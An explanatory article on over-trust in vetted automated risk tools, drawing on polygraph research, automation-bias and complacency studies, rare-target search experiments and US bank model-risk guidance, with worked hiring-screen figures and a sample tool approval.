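# Over-trust in automated risk tools: keeping an approved tool, person or supplier under check

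## What it means to over-trust a vetted risk tool

A risk tool is software that scores, flags or clears a person, organisation, transaction or action according to the risk it seems to pose. Employers use such tools to sort job applications and to check candidates' claims against employment, education and court records. Government agencies use them to screen the records of staff who hold security clearances. Banks score new customers on how likely they are to launder money and check their names against sanctions lists. Purchasing departments run similar checks on suppliers, adding credit and ownership data. Card issuers score each payment before approving it. A recent use is monitoring AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Separate software reads the agent's actions and flags or blocks those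 that look dangerous.

All of these jobs involve more cases than people can read, so the tool goes through every case and people look at the ones it picks out. An organisation normally puts the tool through vetting first, which is the examination a tool, person or supplier must pass before anyone relies on it. Over-trust means relying on the tool more than its accuracy justifies. Passing vetting can encourage over-trust, because people can easily take "approved" to mean "accurate".

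### What a passed examination establishes

Validation, the part of vetting that deals with accuracy, tests whether a tool performs as claimed for a stated use. The result holds for the cases tested, the use the testers had in mind, and the date of the test. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), non-binding guidance issued jointly by three US bank regulators, validation covers a model's limitations as well as its reliability. The guidance also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a monitor that relies on a language model to judge an agent's actions.

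The polygraph, or lie detector, is the clearest example of how much a tool's intended use matters. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff for spies, and a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where examiners could ask about one known event. In that setting the polygraph separated liars from truth-tellers well above chance, though far from perfectly. Security screening has no known event to ask about, only general questions such as whether an employee has ever disclosed secrets. The committee concluded that the results did not justify any inference about the polygraph's accuracy in screening.

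The mix of people tested changes too. The National Research Council calculated how the same test, at the same setting, would perform in two groups. The test had an accuracy index of 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and was set to catch half of all deceivers. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, 81 per cent of those who fail the test are deceptive. If one in 1,000 employees is deceptive, the figure is 0.4 per cent.

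A validation result can also become less reliable over time, though less noticeably. A test from two years ago describes the applicants of that time. Drift is a change in cases, data or behaviour after approval that can make a tool less accurate. For example, a firm may start recruiting abroad, a records provider may change its format, or dishonest applicants may learn what triggers the tool.

### Errors by the tool and errors by its users

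A tool that sorts cases into flagged and cleared can make two kinds of error. A miss is a bad case that the tool clears, as when a smoke alarm stays silent during a kitchen fire. A false alarm is a good case that the tool flags, as when the smoke alarm goes off because someone is making toast.

Omission and commission errors are made by the person using the tool. An omission error is a failure to act because the tool raised no flag. For example, a letter goes out with "form" where the writer meant "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. A commission error is acting on the tool's wrong advice, such as accepting a suggested correction that turns a client's surname into a common noun. A tool's miss leads to an omission error, and its false alarm to a commission error, only if the person doesn't catch the mistake. Human review, in which a person examines the tool's output and has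 the power to change the result, is meant to catch these mistakes.

Two habits underlie the individual errors. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. For example, a driver may stop looking over her shoulder because her parking sensors have always beeped in time. Automation bias is relying on a tool's output instead of checking the other evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

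Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias and treats the two habits as overlapping, with attention central to both. It reports them in experts as well as novices. The distinction is still useful to someone who runs a risk tool, because the remedies differ. A reviewer who never opens a cleared file needs a reason and the time to open it. More time will not much help a reviewer who opens the file, sees two unexplained years in the work history, and passes it because the score is low.

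### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose a firm screens 10,000 applicants a year, of whom 200 are bad risks, meaning people it would turn away if it knew everything about them. Its tool produces these results:

| | Bad risks | Good applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Cleared | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 80 per cent of the bad risks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good applicants. Screening reduces the share of bad risks from one in 50 among all applicants to about one in 234 among those cleared. Yet the tool's overall accuracy, the share of all applicants it classifies correctly, is 94.7 per cent, while a program that cleared everybody would score 98 per cent. When bad cases are rare, a buyer can learn almost nothing from a single accuracy figure. The useful figures are the separate counts of misses and false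 alarms.

When the firm moves the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a file, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The polygraph committee illustrated this trade-off with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the committee thought polygraphs could achieve. If the threshold is set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the test also fails 1,598 loyal employees. If it is set to fail only 39 loyal employees, the test misses 8 of the 10 spies. The National Research Council called this an unacceptable choice for screening the department's staff. The tool in the running example reaches the same 80 per cent catch rate with a third of the false-alarm rate, but the same trade-off applies.

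The rarity of bad risks affects the number of false alarms per correct flag more than the tool's accuracy or threshold does. In the running example, that number is about three. If the firm used the same tool on long-serving staff, of whom perhaps one in 1,000 is a bad risk, and both error rates stayed the same, it would be about 62. A manager who had approved the tool for applicants would therefore have learned very little about how it would perform on staff.

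The firm also notices its tool's false alarms more readily than its misses. Someone investigates the 650 flagged files, so many of the 490 false alarms come to light within weeks. The 40 misses are among files that nobody reopens. A few will surface later as a theft or a forged qualification, perhaps too late for anyone to connect them with the screening. So in daily use the tool seems too strict and hardly ever too lenient.

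### Double-checking the cleared files

A manager who worries about the 40 bad risks among the 9,350 cleared files may ask someone to double-check them all. At ten minutes a file, that takes about 1,560 hours, most of a full-time year. The checker would find a bad risk on average once every 39 hours, or roughly once a working week, and each one looks enough like a good applicant to have passed the tool. She would be right 99.6 per cent of the time if she approved every file without reading it.

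Checking a sample takes less work but does not make bad risks easier to find. If she checks one cleared file in a hundred, or 94 files, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is a bad risk. She would have to check about 675 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Finding no bad risks among 94 files is therefore poor evidence that the cleared files are clean, though a report to the board could easily present it as proof that they are.

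She will make errors too. Suppose she recognises half the bad risks she reads and wrongly rejects one good applicant in a hundred. If she read all 9,350 files, she would stop 20 bad risks and turn away 93 good applicants. If the tool gives a score as well as a verdict, she can probably do better by starting with the files just under the threshold, where misses tend to be more common. That helps less against applicants who have learned to beat the tool, since their scores may be excellent.

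In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this difficulty in industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She added that operators will not monitor equipment well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

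Reading files is more active than watching a dial, so the exact half-hour limit should not be applied to it. Bainbridge's other objection fits risk tools closely. If an organisation installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, it is unclear how a human can then judge which of the computer's outputs to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". Screening offers a partial way out that a control room may lack, because the reviewer can get evidence the tool never had, for example by telephoning a former employer. Without such evidence, the reviewer is repeating the tool's work less consistently.

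### Unchecked outputs and an untested tool

Reviewers over-trust a tool when they stop checking its individual outputs. Even if they check conscientiously, their organisation can over-trust the tool by no longer re-testing it.

Suppose that applicants work out what triggers the tool, and it now catches 100 of the 200 bad risks instead of 160. Misses rise from 40 to 100, and one cleared file in 94 is a bad risk. A careful reviewer who reads 50 cleared files had an 81 per cent chance of finding no bad risks before the change and has a 59 per cent chance after it. She will most likely find none in either year, and however carefully she reads those 50 files, she can't learn from them that the misses have more than doubled. The flagged pile shrinks from 650 files to 590 and holds fewer bad risks, and a manager could easily mistake this for a better class of applicant.

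To find the change, the firm has to compare the tool's outputs with what later proved true of the applicants, including some the tool cleared. The Federal Reserve calls this outcomes analysis and pairs it with monitoring after approval, because a bank's clients, products and markets change. The tool's owner is responsible for both, since a reviewer of individual files has neither the data nor the authority. An organisation can neglect this work for years, as TD Bank did with its transaction monitoring.

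The reverse is just as possible. A firm may re-test the tool every quarter, correctly find that it still misses 40 bad risks a year, and employ reviewers who approve each cleared file in four seconds. The tool then performs exactly as validated, and all 40 are hired. Anyone judging whether a tool is under real check has to examine both the re-testing and the human review, since one can be sound when the other is not.

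Over-trust in a tool can also weaken the controls around it. The polygraph committee warned that overconfidence in screening could lead agencies to relax other safeguards, including the periodic re-investigation of staff and everyday vigilance about security violations. The committee did not measure this effect, but it would be harmful because a firm would need those safeguards to catch the people its tool had cleared by mistake.

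### Too little trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of automation that works "disuse". Misuse can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

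The tool in the running example is prone to disuse because three out of four of its flags fall on good applicants. A recruiter who has cleared a dozen flagged applicants in a row may start approving the rest without checking. She is right that a flag is usually wrong, but a flagged applicant is still twelve times as likely as the average applicant to be a bad risk. If she ignores the flags, the firm hires all 160 bad risks that the tool caught.

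Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's real capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They add that trust can be more or less specific to a system's individual functions. This matters for risk tools because a flag and a clearance from the same tool deserve different treatment. In the example, a flag justifies an investigation but almost never justifies a rejection by itself. A clearance is enough to let most applicants through, but hardly enough for someone who will control the firm's payments.

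They also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A reviewer with 200 files to close by five o'clock may distrust the tool and still follow it every time. A staff survey about confidence in the tool would miss her reliance, but a record of which files she opened, what she looked at and which results she changed might show it.

The aim is to rely on a tool as much as its accuracy justifies, which does not require reading every file it clears. Complacency means monitoring the tool less than is warranted, and how much is warranted depends on the harm a miss could do. Spending 39 hours to find one bad risk makes little sense for seasonal warehouse jobs but may be worthwhile for people who will hold the keys to a vault. A firm is not over-trusting its tool if it leaves cleared files unread after weighing the hours against the harm, using a recent estimate of the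 tool's misses.

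## Why people check a reliable tool less

People check an automated tool less when it has worked steadily and they have other work to do. Psychologists have measured this mostly in flight simulators, where they can make the automation fail on purpose and count how many people notice. The drop in detection is large, but researchers still disagree about how much of it is due to error and how much to a sensible use of limited time.

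### Three tasks at once

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers three jobs on one screen: keeping a marker on a target with a joystick, managing the fuel in a set of tanks, and watching engine gauges for malfunctions. Software also monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. When it missed one, the volunteer was supposed to notice and step in.

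Participants whose software had constant reliability detected 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose software alternated between high and low reliability detected 82 per cent. In a further experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor and detected nearly all the failures.

The failures were therefore easy enough to see. Workload alone does not explain why participants missed them, since the people who detected 82 per cent had the same three jobs. Detection fell sharply when participants had both other work and a tool that behaved steadily. An organisation creates the same combination when it gives a reviewer a consistent tool and a lot of other work.

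The percentages should not be applied to risk tools. Even at its more reliable setting, the software missed one malfunction in eight, while the hiring tool in the running example is wrong about one cleared file in 234. A malfunction also shows on a gauge only briefly, but a file stays available until somebody reads it.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the software fail only once in a session, which is closer to how rarely real tools fail. Participants were less likely to notice the failure if they had several tasks than if they only had to monitor, and less likely to notice it late in the session than early. Someone in that position has seen no earlier failure that would make her more watchful, and if she misses the only one, she has no reason to think that anything happened.

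### A false fire warning and unmarked cancers

Those participants overlooked failures that came with no warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, also tested what professional pilots do when the automation gives a wrong warning. During a simulated flight, the crew received a message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indications remained normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. In a questionnaire, pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

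About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire, which the simulator had never displayed. Reviewers may likewise give sincere but wrong answers when a manager asks what evidence they considered.

The pilots' decision is easier to defend than it looks, because a real engine fire can destroy an aircraft, most airliners can fly on one engine, and false warnings are rare. The false memories are harder to defend, because some pilots believed they had checked when they had not.

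An unmarked mammogram is a closer parallel to a cleared file. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays before a person reads them. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) looked at cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers working without the software detected 46 per cent of these cancers, while those who saw its marks detected 21 per cent, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them.

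The result shows that a clearance can make a reader worse at spotting the cases the tool has missed. If seeing "cleared" reduced detection in the same proportion for the checker in the running example, she would find about nine of the 40 bad risks instead of 20. The result does not show that the software does more harm than good overall, because the test set contained far more software misses than readers would meet in a clinic.

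### How attention leaves the tool

People start checking a reliable tool less when other work competes for their attention. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review for the US research organisation MITRE, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent cause. This fits the 1993 experiment, in which participants missed few failures when they had nothing else to do.

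People give their attention to tasks whose neglect gets noticed. A recruiter who stops answering candidates' emails gets a full inbox and complaints, but if she stops reading files the tool has cleared, they stay cleared and her queue gets shorter. She can stop checking without ever deciding to trust the tool, just by dealing with whatever is most pressing.

Each uneventful day makes the arrangement seem safer. A checker who recognises half the bad risks among the cleared files finds one in about 468 files, or one every nine weeks at 50 files a week. On most days, careful and careless reading produce the same result, and even when she misses a bad risk, nothing happens that day. She comes to believe that skipping files does no harm, because the harm appears later and in another department.

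Trust built up in this way can persist despite evidence against it. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which pilots could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid. When the aid failed, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure.

A reliable tool also makes responsibility easier to share. The reviewer knows that the tool has checked the file, and the tool's owner knows that a reviewer will see it, so each can reasonably treat the other as the safeguard. Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily fix this, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects decisions by teams as well as individuals. A firm that counts the tool and two reviewers as three checks may have only one in practice.

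Finally, people can look at the evidence without taking it in. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, and participants still monitored them poorly. A reviewer may scroll through a whole file and miss what is wrong with it because she is reading to confirm a result she already has.

The 2010 review found that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. One reason may be that ordinary practice with a reliable tool means more days when nothing goes wrong. Expertise helps a reviewer recognise a bad case only if she attends to the evidence.

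### When bad cases are rare

Cleared files would be hard to check even if the reviewer had never seen the tool's result, because so few of them are bad. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

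People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) had people search simulated baggage X-rays. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. The searchers could still tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, but they had in effect raised their threshold for stopping a bag, much as a firm can raise the threshold of its tool.

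That shift may explain an apparent failure to replicate. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal cases shown to readers of chest images from 28 per cent to 2 per cent and found no significant effect on accuracy. They measured accuracy with an index that covers all thresholds at once, like the one the National Research Council used for the polygraph. That index can stay the same while readers become more reluctant to report abnormalities, so the result does not rule out a rise in misses.

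In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back an answer they had just given, and the tendency to miss rare targets mostly disappeared. They argue that people who press "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start pressing it too fast, and often realise their mistake a moment later. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance in a harder search resembling baggage screening, people still missed many of the rare targets.

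Both kinds of miss could occur in file review. An "undo" button might help a reviewer who clicks "approve" and then remembers the odd reference, but not one who never noticed it. Reading a file is slower than searching a picture, so the percentages will probably differ. But bad risks make up only 0.4 per cent of the cleared files, a lower rate than any Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2005.

### Whether checking less is rational

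In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the whole idea of complacency. They argued that even someone who divides her attention perfectly among several things will miss some failures, because they occur while she is looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the person should have looked, given the costs and the likelihood of failure, and show that she looked less often. The 33 per cent detection rate in the 1993 experiment does not by itself establish that anyone checked too little.

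*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. However, their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing trust should have made it worse.

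In the model, the best pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was. This result depends on the costs in the simulation and does not hold for a queue of files, where the value of a check depends directly on how many bad risks the tool has cleared.

In the running example, suppose that a check costs $20 and always finds the fault if there is one. Of the 9,350 cleared files, 40 are bad risks, so the firm pays for 233.75 checks, on average, to find one:

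233.75 × $20 = $4,675

Checking a cleared file at random pays only if hiring a bad risk would cost the firm more than $4,675. If the cost is lower, the firm should want its reviewer to leave cleared files unread, and it would be unfair to call her complacent for doing so.

The break-even figure changes a lot with the assumptions. The table uses the figures already given for a checker who recognises half the bad risks, a checker whose detection falls as it did in the mammography study, and the tool once applicants have learned to beat it.

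| Situation | Checks needed to find one bad risk | A check pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Checker finds every bad risk | 234 | $4,675 |
| Checker finds half | 468 | $9,350 |
| Checker finds 23 per cent after seeing the clearance | 1,024 | about $20,500 |
| Tool now misses 100 bad risks; checker finds every one | 94 | about $1,880 |

Checking looks like a waste of money when reviewers do it poorly. If the firm counted only what its distracted reviewers caught, it might conclude that cleared files are hardly worth reading, even though better reading conditions would cut the cost of each catch by half or more. The calculation also leaves out good applicants whom reviewers wrongly reject, and counting them would raise the break-even figure further.

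The last row is harder to reconcile with the claim that reviewers check less because it is rational. A check is now worth two and a half times as much, but the reviewer cannot see the change in her own files. Unless the firm tells her, she keeps checking at a rate that used to be right, which can be reasonable given what she knows but still wrong for the firm.

Her incentives also differ from the firm's, because she spends the ten minutes reading the file and the firm bears the loss if a bad risk gets through. If nobody will ever trace a miss back to her, the firm's loss gives her no personal reason to read the file, however large it is. Under Moray and Inagaki's test, the reviewer can therefore be blameless while the organisation that set her workload and incentives is at fault.

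### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made the more basic complaint in *Human Factors and Folk Models* that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that seems to explain a problem but only renames it. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is that he missed the warning. No observation could prove her wrong, and the label fits almost any accident in which someone failed to notice something.

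Accident statistics give the complaint some support. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005. The most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity", found in 75 per cent of them. A cause found in three-quarters of cases does little to help an investigator distinguish one from another. The article also quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that citing complacency blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

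Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that these three states can be measured separately from the errors they are supposed to explain, that they predict performance, and that they call for different remedies. For example, an overloaded person needs less work, while someone who trusts a system too much needs better information about its failures.

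The simulator experiments support part of this reply. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh changed the conditions first and then counted missed failures, so their result does not depend on inferring a state of mind from an accident. Detection fell from 82 to 33 per cent, and that drop needs an explanation whether or not "complacency" is the right word for it.

Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait are less convincing. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a complacency questionnaire in the early 1990s, with items such as whether people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues (2001), who gave the questionnaire to 40 students before a multi-task simulation. High scorers did worse at monitoring the automation, as expected, but they also did worse at a manual tracking task. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.60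 with a measure of proneness to boredom and 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses of attention. High scores may therefore have reflected inattention more than trust.

Innes-Jones, an industrial safety specialist whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, suggested replacing the label "complacent" with two questions: whether the person failed to see the risk, or saw it and accepted it. A near miss in the rail review shows how this helps. A track team had walked back from a job in Doncaster without incident while trains were still running, so they saw no problem in doing it again after lunch. Investigators who ask why the walk seemed safe, instead of calling the team complacent and ending the inquiry there, can trace the decision to the uneventful first trip and then look at the rules about when trains must stop.

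A firm investigating a bad hire can do the same. It should conclude that the reviewer was complacent only if it has worked out how much checking the job warranted and shown that she did less. Otherwise, it still needs to ask how many files she had, what she knew about the tool's misses, and whether her work had ever given her reason to think a cleared file could be bad.

### Experiments with AI advice

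The simulator studies are decades old, and their automation followed simple rules. Recent experiments show that people also follow wrong advice labelled as coming from AI. These experiments are weaker evidence of what happens after months of good advice, because all of them were short and the advice in the two largest was wrong about half the time.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten figures, presented as "according to the AI", and had to say whether each was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the others did not.

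Participants who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent. The extra work seems to have shifted their threshold for rejecting a figure, as rarity did for the baggage searchers. If reviewers of a risk tool must write a page of reasons to challenge a clearance, and nothing to accept it, they will probably challenge fewer clearances, and a missed bad risk may do far more harm than a needless query.

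The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment when discussing how automation bias persists with new AI tools. It correctly says that people made fewer corrections when correcting took effort, but does not mention that accuracy held up. It also says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven, though three figures are a poor substitute for a year of uneventful use.

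Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect.

Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the definition rules printed on the screen. All participants saw the supposed AI figures, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors they would have made without them. The results do suggest that a reviewer who catches a tool's typing errors may still overlook its errors of judgement.

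In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 per cent. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same estimate when they assess an image twice.

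Half the images came with a time limit, and on these the experts relied more on the AI's estimate. They were not misled more often, but their errors were larger when they were misled. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a decision made with a tool may therefore partly reflect her confidence in the tool.

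The new evidence seems to differ from the old mainly on whether training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted figures were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

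Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, so the gap may partly reflect who it admits. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, although the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The experiment covered only commission errors, so it did not test whether cadets would notice a danger that the system had failed to flag. Its results are compatible with the 2010 review's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, since the cadets still made commission errors, though less often.

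The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, because chance decided whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust, and it would be if the description were a reliable guide to accuracy.

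## Approving a tool: tested uses, limits and expiry

The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, although the description left out what the tests had covered. Staff who hear that a risk tool is "approved" are in much the same position. An approval is useful to them only if it states what the organisation tested the tool for, on whom, how often the tool was wrong, and when the result expires.

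### What to write down

An approval should first state the use that the firm tested. In the running example, the tool picks out applicants for a person to investigate. If nobody writes that down, a busy recruitment team may start rejecting flagged applicants automatically. The firm would then turn away 490 good applicants a year to keep out 160 bad risks, even though the tool was performing exactly as it did in the test. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider analysing the new use and reviewing the existing controls.

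The approval should also state which population the test data covered and when the data were collected. Suppose the firm tested the tool on domestic applicants and then starts recruiting abroad. Foreign applicants now account for 40 of the 200 bad risks, and the tool catches only 12 of them because it can search few foreign records. It still catches 128 of the other 160. The overall catch rate falls only from 80 to 70 per cent, which hides a rate of 30 per cent for foreign applicants. If the approval records that the test included only domestic applicants, a manager can see that foreign applicants need a separate test.

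The approval should state the threshold at which the miss and false-alarm rates were measured, because both rates depend on it. If 650 flags a year are too many for the investigators, somebody may quietly raise the threshold until the tool flags 400, and the firm will keep quoting a miss rate that no longer applies. The approval should also explain how the testers found out which of the cleared applicants the tool should have flagged. If they investigated only flagged files, they have no figure for misses, and a reader can easily mistake the missing figure for a miss rate of zero.

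Known gaps are things the tool cannot check, such as foreign court records or whether a referee is lying for a friend. If the approval doesn't list them, a reviewer may assume that the tool has covered them, much as the mammogram readers were reassured by the absence of a mark. A list of gaps shows her where to start checking when she opens a cleared file.

The owner should be a named person with the authority to suspend the tool. Otherwise the recruiters may assume that the IT department is monitoring it, while the IT department checks only that it is running. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker, asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Most firms could usefully ask the same question about their older tools.

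The owner should not be the only person who tests the tool. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge of a model depends on incentives, competence and influence. Even a competent owner has the wrong incentives if her bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

Finally, the approval should state when it expires and which events require the firm to review it again. If it doesn't list those events, the firm can replace its records provider and carry on under an approval that describes the old one. An approval with no expiry date also stays in force until somebody notices that something has gone wrong.

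For the running example, all of this fits into a paragraph:

> From 1 March 2026, recruiters may use version 4.2 of the screening tool, with the threshold at 70, to choose which applicants for domestic jobs an investigator examines. They may not reject anyone on a flag alone, and nobody may use the tool on existing staff. The firm tested it on the 10,000 people who applied from within the country in 2025. Investigators had already checked these applicants' histories without seeing the tool's results. The tool missed 40 of 200 bad risks (20 per cent) and flagged 490 of 9,800 good applicants (5 per cent). It does not search foreign court records and cannot detect a referee who lies. Ruth Pell, head of staff security, is responsible for the tool and may suspend it. She must reopen this approval before any new use, recruitment abroad, change of threshold or records provider, or vendor update.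 The approval lapses on 28 February 2027. After that, recruiters may use the tool only under a written extension from the finance director, for 60 days at most.

Few firms could afford to investigate 10,000 applicants for a test. A smaller test is acceptable if the approval gives the counts as well as the percentages. A tool that catches 16 of 20 bad risks has the same 80 per cent catch rate as one that catches 160 of 200, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, compared with 74 to 85 per cent for the larger sample.

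### Fixed dates and triggers

A fixed re-validation date works even if nobody has noticed a change. That matters most when applicants learn to beat the tool.

With a fixed date, a change can go undetected until the next test. In the earlier example, applicants' learning raised misses from 40 to 100 a year, which is five extra a month. If the firm re-validates once a year and the change comes at a random moment, it continues for an average of six months before the next test, and an average of 30 extra bad risks get through. With quarterly tests, an average of seven or eight get through.

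Whether quarterly tests are worth the money depends on how often such changes occur. Suppose one comes every three years and each bad hire costs the firm $10,000. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests then prevents 7.5 bad hires a year on average:

(30 − 7.5) ÷ 3 × $10,000 = $75,000 a year

The three additional tests therefore pay for themselves if each costs less than $25,000. This assumes that a test always detects the change and that the firm fixes the tool at once, so the real break-even cost is lower.

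A trigger is an event that starts a re-validation before the scheduled date. The usual triggers are a new product, a new population and a vendor update. A bank's new product might be instant payments, which leave less time to stop a suspicious transfer and may attract different criminals. A new population may have fewer records for the tool to search, as with the foreign applicants. A vendor update can change the tool's scores for the same cases.

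Triggers avoid the delay, but someone has to recognise that an event may affect the tool. A director opening an office in Lisbon is probably not thinking about the screening software, and a vendor may install an update over a weekend. The firm can make this check routine, for example by adding a question about screening to the form for opening an office and requiring advance notice of updates in the vendor's contract.

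Most firms should use both, because triggers cover deliberate changes and the expiry date covers changes that nobody reports. A triggered test should postpone the expiry date only if it covers the whole tool. If Pell tests only the foreign applicants in November, she won't learn whether domestic applicants have found a way round the tool.

Something also has to change when the approval expires. If everyone carries on as before, staff learn that the date is a formality. But switching the tool off could do more harm than relying on an old test, because the tool was catching 160 bad risks a year when last tested. The sample approval therefore lets someone other than the owner grant a short extension. The Federal Reserve suggests similar precautions when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

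### How US bank supervisors dropped the annual review

For 15 years, US banks worked under guidance that combined scheduled model reviews with reviews triggered by changes. The 2011 document, SR 11-7, advised banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted" to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The Federal Reserve also considered it essential to evaluate whether changes in products, clients or market conditions called for a change in the model, and to verify any extension of the model beyond its original scope.

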